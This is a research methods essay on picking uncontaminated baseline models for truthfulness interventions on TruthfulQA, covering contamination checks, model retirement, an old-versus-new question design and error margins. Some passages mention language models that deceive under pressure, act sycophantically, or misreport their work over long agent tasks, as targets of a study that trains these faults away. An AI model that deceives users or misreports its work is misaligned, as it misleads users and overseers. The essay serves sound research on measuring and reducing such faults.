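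Gains on weak and strong models are easier to compare when measured as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes. A rise from 40% to 55% and a rise from 80% to 85% both close 25% of the gap. Results from several tests were combined by taking the geometric mean, which for two tests is the square root of the product. A method that closes 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another therefore scores 20%, and a method that closes none of the gap on one test scores zero. The measure is less precise for models that already score near 100%, because the remaining gap is so small that a few answers can change the result a lot.

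### Reasoning, search and long tasks

Most TruthfulQA answers are one to three sentences long, and in the best-known steering experiments the model wrote them immediately. Many current systems write a long chain of reasoning before answering, and they can search the web or carry out a task in many steps. Each of these differences changes the baseline and what the intervention affects.

Reasoning may already provide some of the improvement that an intervention once did. In Sun's tests, step-by-step reasoning helped where steering and DoLa did not. Instructing a model to reason step by step should add less if it already does so by default. Steering might also behave differently. Li and colleagues derived ITI's shift from short reference answers, but in a reasoning model it would act on thousands of intermediate steps, including ones where the model considers a false claim in order to reject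 it. The results on LLaMA don't show whether this would help or do harm.

A model with search can repeat misconceptions from pages it has just read, in addition to those it learned in training. A steering direction that brings out stored facts has no obvious way to correct errors from those pages.

Long tasks differ most from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and doesn't measure whether an agent misreports what it did over hours of work. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only in work lasting days, and point out that researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. Their audits used conversations of one, three or five turns, which is closer to real use than a single question but still brief.

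### Methods found on small models and retested on larger ones

The main part of Chen and colleagues' study is the most thorough recent test of whether methods developed on small models transfer. For each of ten faults, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open model, and tried them one after another for up to 48 hours. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. Four of the faults concern truthfulness.

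| Fault | What the study measured | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's false belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Deception | Stating something the model privately knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling what it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

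The agents could see their scores on three to five tests for each fault, but not the test questions. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on test data, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues kept one more test hidden from the agents. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method scored higher than the untrained model on that test.

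Chen and colleagues then applied one leading method for each fault to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement on the hidden test remained. In automated conversations designed to provoke each fault, the trained models also did better than the untrained ones in almost every case, at both sizes. The conversations are stronger evidence because they played no part in choosing which methods to try on the larger models. The hidden test did, so some of the chosen methods' advantage on it could be luck.

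The range of sizes is modest. For deception, the larger model was 4.5 times the size of Gemma-2-2B, or about nine billion parameters, which is still small by the usual definition. A 405-billion-parameter model is about 200 times the size of a two-billion-parameter one. The agents also reduced all ten faults on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but those were new searches, as was the work on Claude Opus 4.8. These searches show that automated trial and error can find something that works on a larger model. They did not retest the methods found on the small models, so they are not evidence that those methods transfer to frontier models.

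When the agents in the study optimised a method on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. This may help explain why steering methods fitted only on TruthfulQA have transferred poorly. About 74% of the methods built their training material partly from the small model's own answers, without a stronger model to imitate. Models with two to seven billion parameters could evidently produce enough good answers to learn from. The objection that small models lack the needed ability also applies less to some faults than to others, because admitting uncertainty or resisting a user's pressure requires fewer stored facts than correcting a misconception about medicine.

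### What old and small models still offer

These limits concern how far a result generalizes. An old or small model still has advantages over a current hosted system for finding out whether a method works at all, and why.

Experiments on small models are easier to repeat. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 methods, which would have been impractical if each had needed a full training run on a large system. Repetition helps in truthfulness research because many of the disputed gains are a few points, and a researcher who can run each condition ten times can distinguish such a gain from chance. But testing many methods makes the best one look better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this of their own figures, which cover about 150 scored methods. The winner of such a search therefore needs a fresh test.

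Another reason to use older or small models is access to their weights and, for some, their training data. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that researchers often choose a model without examining the choice, even though it limits the conclusions they can validly draw. This is a reason to study contamination with a model such as Pythia, whose training data is public, rather than a closed model that performs better.

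Downloaded weights also remain available, whereas companies can withdraw hosted models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) lists the release dates of hosted models and their actual or planned withdrawal dates.

| Hosted model | Released | Withdrawal date | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first dated version | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 1,108 days |
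| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 774 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 397 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 491 days |

*When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models and found that in 2026 the median tested model was 531 days old when the results appeared online. The last three models in the table were each available for less time than that, so by the time a typical result on one of them appeared, readers could no longer use the model to check it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) tracks the same problem in medicine, and puts open-weight models in a separate category because no company sets a retirement date for them.

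The lag also makes published studies of "current" models less current than they seem. Stephen Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes an April 2026 paper that concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. The only model tested was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. An experiment on GPT-J, by contrast, is not presented as a description of the latest systems.

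How long a result stays useful depends on how the researcher states it. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) uses the term "claim currency" for how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after models and tools have changed. Later releases cannot make "ITI raised Alpaca's score in this experiment" false, because it describes a fixed model. A general claim such as "Steering makes language models truthful" needs new evidence as the population of models changes. Explanations of why a method works tend to fall between the two. If a steering method works because a model stores true answers that it doesn't give, a researcher can check whether a newer model also does this before trying the method on it.

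Testing several models helps show which results are specific to one model. Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, sees little value in ranking models that will be obsolete by the time anyone reads the paper, but thinks it is well worth looking for behaviour they share. A gain that appears in GPT-J, Pythia and a recent open model is more likely to hold in other models than a larger gain that appears in only one of the three.

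A clean model can be fairly recent. Chen and colleagues give MASK, published in 2025, as an example of a public test of deception. Gemma-2-2B came out in 2024, so its original weights are clean for MASK by release date. It has far more knowledge than GPT-2, and researchers can still download it and train it on one graphics processor. For new tests, researchers can therefore avoid contamination without using models that have too little knowledge for the method to work.

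## How to choose a baseline model

The right baseline model depends on the claim. To test whether a steering method's gain on TruthfulQA comes from memorised answers, a researcher can use any model from before September 2021 that responds to steering, even an obsolete one. To show that the method makes today's chat models more truthful, the researcher needs to test at least one of them, whatever its training data contained.

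It helps to first write out the full claim, such as "this steering method raises the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA for open chat models of about eight billion parameters". A clean model must predate the test named in the claim. It should also give the researcher as much access to its internals as the method needs, handle the format that the score requires, and resemble the kind of model the claim is about.

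### Eight criteria

| Criterion | Reason | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean for the named test | Memorised answers can inflate a gain or hide it | A release date before the test's publication, or a search of all the training data |
| Documented data and lineage | A leak can enter at any stage, or through a parent model | Name every parent model and dataset, with versions |
| Fixed, downloadable weights | Other people can repeat the experiment | Download the file and record its checksum, a short code computed from its contents |
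| Enough knowledge | Steering cannot bring out a fact the model never learned | Ask for the same facts plainly, without the misleading wording |
| Room to improve | A model with few errors has few to correct | Run the unmodified model on a sample of questions |
| A format the model can follow | The method might otherwise help only with the format | Easy questions in the same format, on which the model should do far better than chance |
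| Compatibility with the intervention | Some methods need internal access or long prompts | Apply the method to a few prompts and check that ordinary text stays fluent |
| Resemblance to the systems in the claim | Gains may depend on size or post-training | Compare size, post-training, and use of reasoning or search |

A baseline model's documented lineage needs to include its fine-tuning data, because two models with the same base can score differently if one was trained on the test questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six complete tests. The second model scored 10.8 points higher on average across those tests, although it had slightly less training data.

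Knowledge is the hardest criterion to test. The trivia questions that Lin and colleagues used as controls test general knowledge and the ability to handle the format together, but they don't test the particular fact behind each TruthfulQA question. To test for that fact, a researcher could compare the probabilities the model assigns to a plain statement of it and to the opposite statement, in a context such as a medical reference page. The result is only an estimate, because a model may produce the true statement in one context but not in another.

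Researchers also need to check that a model can handle the test format before they treat a low score as room to improve. None of the models that Lin and colleagues tested in 2021 did significantly better than guessing on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. This could mean that the models repeated misconceptions or that they could not do the task at all.

### Where the criteria conflict

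Most of the conflicts between criteria involve age. An older model is more likely to be uncontaminated, but it usually knows less, follows instructions less well and differs more from current systems. Post-training makes a model easier to test and more like the systems people use, but TruthfulQA questions leaked into many chat models at that stage. Developers of the strongest systems rarely publish their training data, so a researcher who insists on searchable data has to accept a model that resembles current systems less closely.

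Room to improve can conflict with knowledge too, because developers now train most chat models to give the true answers they have learned.

The method must be able to run on the baseline model. The model must also be uncontaminated if the study claims that memorised answers don't explain the gain. The other criteria are matters of degree, and a second model can often supply what the first lacks, so two imperfect models usually make a better study than a single compromise.

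### Four strategies compared

Running an old model on the old test takes the least work, because checking that the model predates the test is enough to show that it is uncontaminated. However, the model has limited knowledge and differs from current systems.

The second strategy is to use a model with public training data and search that data for the test material. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can plausibly fill gaps in historical records, so they needed documents that were not in the model's training data. They considered it unreliable to infer from a model's behaviour whether it had been trained on a document, so they chose OLMo 2, whose developers had released the training data. They searched that data for every sentence of 20,686 documents on Black history and thought, and dropped every document with at least 100 matches, about 21%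 of the collection.

As a check, OLMo 2 generated continuations for 500 documents flagged by the search and 500 unflagged ones. Its continuations were slightly closer to the real text for the flagged documents (average similarity 0.301, compared with 0.278). This difference is consistent with memorisation, but the flagged documents might also be more predictable.

The matching rule counts every match in every training document, so it would flag a document for one stock phrase found on 100 web pages but could miss a short speech that appears in full once in the training data. The flagged documents were on average about three and a half times as long as the rest, which suggests that length affected the result. For TruthfulQA, a better rule would look for each question near one of its answers.

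*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Apertus, a newer Swiss model family with public training data, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its developers published the scripts for rebuilding the training data, along with intermediate versions of the models. They also used a training objective that suppresses word-for-word recall, even of text that the model saw 128 times. Asking Apertus to complete a test question from memory would therefore reveal little about whether it was trained on that question, and researchers should search the training data instead.

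The third strategy is to test a current model on new questions. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) did this for the unfiltered questions in TruthfulQA's misconceptions category. They wrote a matching set without using language models and checked in four ways that the two sets were alike. A classifier trained to tell the sets apart was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People asked to pick the new question out of three were right 31.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. The other two checks compared the questions' meaning and difficulty.

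Of 20 models tested on both the public TruthfulQA questions and the new ones, some scored up to 16 points higher on the public set. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Practice on similar questions should help with both sets, so the gap is the most direct evidence that exposure to TruthfulQA has raised later models' scores.

The comparison assumes that the two sets are equally hard, and Haimes and colleagues tested this on models that they judged to be older than TruthfulQA. GPT-NeoX-20B gave the most precise result, with a difference of 1.3 points between the two scores and an error of 2.8. For OpenAI's Davinci-002 the error was 8.0 points, too large to rule out a substantial difference in difficulty. Old models can also be too weak to reveal such a difference. The researchers compare them to a primary-school pupil, who might get the same mark on a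 test covering all of school mathematics and on one that mixes easier school problems with university ones.

New questions also become unusable over time, because later models may have trained on them. Parts of this set have been online since January 2024, so it cannot be used for a 2026 model. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, add that outsiders can't tell whether a developer kept training a closed model after its stated cutoff. A researcher can avoid that problem by downloading the weights first and writing the questions afterwards. Musawi and Lu prefer tests that a computer can generate without end, such as simple ciphers. That works when a rule determines the answer, but not for questions about popular misconceptions, which no rule can generate.

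A second kind of evidence can help when dates don't settle whether a model was trained on the test data. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) used TOFU, a test with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on facts about these authors, trained them to forget some of those facts, and measured how well the forgetting worked in five languages. The experiment needed starting models that had not been trained on text about the invented authors. But the dates don't rule this out, because TOFU appeared in January 2024, before either model's release, and the late-2023 cutoff that people commonly attribute to Qwen2.5 is unofficial.

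Xiang and colleagues therefore measured how much the unmodified models' answers overlapped with the correct ones. Qwen2.5 scored 0.44 and Gemma 0.37. The original TOFU study had reported similar scores, 0.44 for Phi-1.5 and 0.36 for Llama 2, both of which were released before the test and so cannot have been trained on it. The comparison therefore shows no sign of a leak, though Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot rule one out. The measure is crude, since in their trial it matched human markers' judgments on only 62–68% of answers, and a model that had memorised a few of the test's authors could easily have scored about the same.

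The last strategy is to train a model only on text from before a fixed date. Pythia comes close for TruthfulQA, because its training text ends in 2020. A purpose-built model could use a September 2021 cutoff, a current design and far more text. Its developers could also train a second model with the same design on the same text plus later material. Comparing the two would isolate the effect of the later material better than any comparison between existing models.

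Cost is the main obstacle to training a new baseline only on text from before a cutoff date. Training Apertus took 15 trillion tokens and up to 4,096 graphics processors, and a much smaller model might know too little. Dates on web pages can also be wrong, because people edit old pages. Post-training data needs the same cutoff, since examples written by a newer model could introduce later text.

Private tests and canary strings also offer useful but incomplete protection. A private test is hard to leak, but outsiders have to trust the organisation that keeps it. A canary string is an unusual marker that test authors put in their files so that developers can filter those files out. It fails when someone copies the questions without the marker.

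### A worked choice for TruthfulQA

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a new steering method makes current open chat models more truthful on TruthfulQA, and that the improvement doesn't come from memorised answers. The table compares six candidate models, which all have downloadable weights and allow steering. GPT-2 XL is the largest version of GPT-2, and Qwen3.5 9B represents current open-weight models.

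| Model | Clean for TruthfulQA? | Public data? | Plain knowledge | Room to improve | Handles the format? | Like current systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Yes | No | Doubtful | Large (scores 20.8%) | With a short prompt | No |
| GPT-J | Yes | Yes | Good on control questions | Large (scores 18.2%) | With example questions | No |
| Pythia 12B | Yes | Yes | Measure first | Measure first | Weak on explicit questions | No |
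| LLaMA-7B | Uncertain | No | More than its answers reflect | Large (scores 21–31%) | With example questions | Slightly |
| OLMo 2 7B | Uncertain until searched | Yes | Measure first | Measure first | Chat version should | Partly |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Uncertain | No | Probably good | Possibly small | Yes | Yes |

The scores are percentages of answers that are truthful and informative. LLaMA-7B's range comes from different studies with different judges.

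GPT-J is the best uncontaminated choice. It did well on the control questions, people have graded its answers to the full test, and at six billion parameters it is fairly close in size to Qwen3.5 9B. Pythia would be a useful second uncontaminated model, but it has the same training text as GPT-J, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-2 XL has different training text, so successful steering on it would be a good check, but a failure would mean little.

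LLaMA-7B is a poor choice for an uncontaminated baseline but a good positive control, a model on which the researcher already expects an effect. If the original steering method has no effect when rerun on LLaMA-7B, the researcher should check the code and grading for errors before drawing conclusions from a failure on GPT-J.

LLaMA-7B's low score does not make it a safe baseline. Xiang and colleagues trained models to withhold facts about certain authors, then restored about 50% of that knowledge in Qwen2.5 and 90% in Gemma by adding a single direction to the activations. They derived the direction from the difference between each model before and after this training, so a general truth direction might recover much less. But the result makes it plausible that steering could recover leaked test answers.

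OLMo 2 falls between the clean and current models. Its training text runs past 2021 and may include TruthfulQA, but the researcher can search that text for the questions and report the gain with and without any that appear there. For a first study, GPT-J and Qwen3.5 9B are the essential pair, with LLaMA-7B as the control. If Qwen3.5 9B is also available without post-training, adding that version would help separate the effect of post-training from that of age.

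### Old and new models on old and new questions

The researcher applies the same intervention to both models and measures the gain separately on questions from TruthfulQA and on new questions about equally old misconceptions. The new questions are written after Qwen3.5 9B's release and kept offline until the experiment is over. They should match the 380 unfiltered questions in TruthfulQA, because the GPT-3 model used to filter the others is no longer available.

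A direction from one model has no meaning inside another, so applying the same intervention to both means following the same procedure in each. The researcher fits the directions separately in each model on a third set of questions, and chooses the layer and strength by the same rule. Neither test set may influence those choices.

GPT-J cannot have memorised either set. Any difference between its two gains must therefore come from the questions themselves, or from chance. The current model's two gains can also differ because of contamination, so the contamination effect is roughly

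D = (current model's gain on old questions − its gain on new ones) − (GPT-J's gain on old questions − its gain on new ones).

If the current model gains 9 points on the old questions and 3 on the new, while GPT-J gains 10 and 8, D is (9 − 3) − (10 − 8), or 4 points. The table shows some simpler patterns, using invented gains.

| GPT-J, old | GPT-J, new | Current, old | Current, new | Likely explanation |
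|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | The method works on both models, and memorised answers don't explain the gain |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | The method works, but the current model no longer needs it or doesn't respond to it |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | The current model already gives memorised answers, which hides the gain on the old test |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | The method brings out memorised answers and does little else |
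| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | The gain depends on something particular to TruthfulQA, such as its wording |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | The method needs knowledge or abilities that GPT-J lacks |

The last two rows show why both comparisons are necessary. Without GPT-J, the fifth pattern would look like contamination of the current model. Without the new questions, the sixth would look the same as the fourth, and a researcher might dismiss a method that works.

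D assumes that any difference between the question sets affects both models' gains equally, which is doubtful if one model is near a perfect score. Comparing the share of errors the method removes, as well as the gain in points, helps with this. If a leak also improves the current model's answers to unseen questions, that model's gain on the new questions is distorted too, and D understates the distortion. Checks for wording cues apply to all four gains.

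### The sampling error of a gain

A different 817 questions would have produced a somewhat different gain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible ones, and recommends working with the change on each question instead of the two overall scores. For answers that are either right or wrong, the calculation is short. Let c be the share of questions that the intervention corrects, s the share that it spoils, and n the number of questions. The gain is c − s, and its 95% margin of error is

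1.96 × √[(c + s − (c − s)²) / n].

If an intervention corrects 10% of 817 questions and spoils 5%, the gain is 5 points, give or take 2.6.

| Questions | Corrected | Spoiled | Gain | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 817 | 10% | 5% | 5 points | ±2.6 |
| 817 | 25% | 20% | 5 points | ±4.6 |
| 380 | 10% | 5% | 5 points | ±3.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 5 points | ±7.5 |

The first two rows have the same gain, but the method in the second row changes three times as many answers, so its gain is less certain. Readers can't see this difference if a paper gives only the scores before and after, say 40% and 45%. They would have to treat the two scores as unrelated, which gives a margin of 4.8 points, nearly twice the correct figure for the first row.

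A true gain has to be larger than the 2.6-point margin for an experiment to detect it reliably. With the first row's mix of changes, 817 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 3.8 points. A method that removes a quarter of a model's errors will produce a gain that large only if the unmodified model gets at least 15% of the questions wrong, which a researcher can check in advance.

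The two-by-two design needs many more questions because D combines the errors of four gains. With 380 old and 380 new questions, and the same mix of changes throughout, the margin of error on D is about 7.7 points if the four errors are independent. A study of that size would sometimes miss even the contrasts of 9 or 10 points in the table of patterns. To have an 80% chance of detecting a D of 5 points, the researcher would need about 1,850 questions in each set, more than twice the length of TruthfulQA. A small study can therefore reveal a large contamination effect but cannot establish that there is none.

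If a model's answers vary from run to run, asking each question several times reduces the error. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against reducing this variation by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can make the estimate worse.

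These margins are probably too small for TruthfulQA because they treat its questions as unrelated, when some are near-duplicates. For example, one asks for something only humans can do, another asks for a trait that makes humans unique, and their reference answers are almost the same. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the margin of error on a reading test with many questions per passage. TruthfulQA's groups are smaller, so the correction should be smaller too. The software library in *evalci* (2026) can make this adjustment.

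*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two further checks that would suit truthfulness studies. The first is to run the whole comparison on two samples of answers from the same unmodified model, where the true difference is zero. If this shows a gain, the analysis is faulty. The second is to decide in advance how large a gain must be to matter. If the threshold is 3 points, a measured gain of zero with a margin of error of 2.6 points supports the claim that the method makes no important difference, but a margin of 3.9 points leaves the question open.

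### What a paper should report

Few developers publish enough information for readers to judge contamination. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the main models of 30 developers as of September 2024. Only nine developers gave enough information to assess train-test overlap, the extent to which test data appears in training data. Four of them released their training data, and five published an analysis. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should report an overlap figure with every score on a public test, much as statisticians report confidence intervals.

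An overlap figure should come with a description of how it was measured. A search for matching words can flag a stock phrase from law-school admission tests ("Which one of the following could be...") as well as a complete leaked question, and it misses translations and paraphrases. The figure should also cover every stage of training, not just pretraining.

A paper on a truthfulness intervention should report the following.

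- The exact name and version of each baseline model, its release date, its parent models and the checksum of its weights.
- The overlap between the test and the model's training data, with the search method, or a statement that nobody outside the company can measure it.
- The overlap between the test and any data used to fit or tune the intervention.
- The unmodified model's results on easy questions in the same format and on plain versions of the facts.
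- The number of answers corrected and spoiled, with the gain and its margin, for each model and each set of questions.
- The judge, the prompt, the sampling temperature, and how often the model declined to answer before and after.
- How many methods and settings the researchers tried before choosing the one they report.

For the example above, the main result fits on one line.

| Questions | Unmodified | With steering | Corrected | Spoiled | Gain (95% interval) |
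|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 817 | 40.0% | 45.0% | 82 | 41 | 5.0 points (2.4 to 7.7) |

In the worked example, the overlap entry for GPT-J would be "none possible, released three months before the test". For Qwen3.5 9B it would be "unknown", so the paper would have to rely on the new questions.
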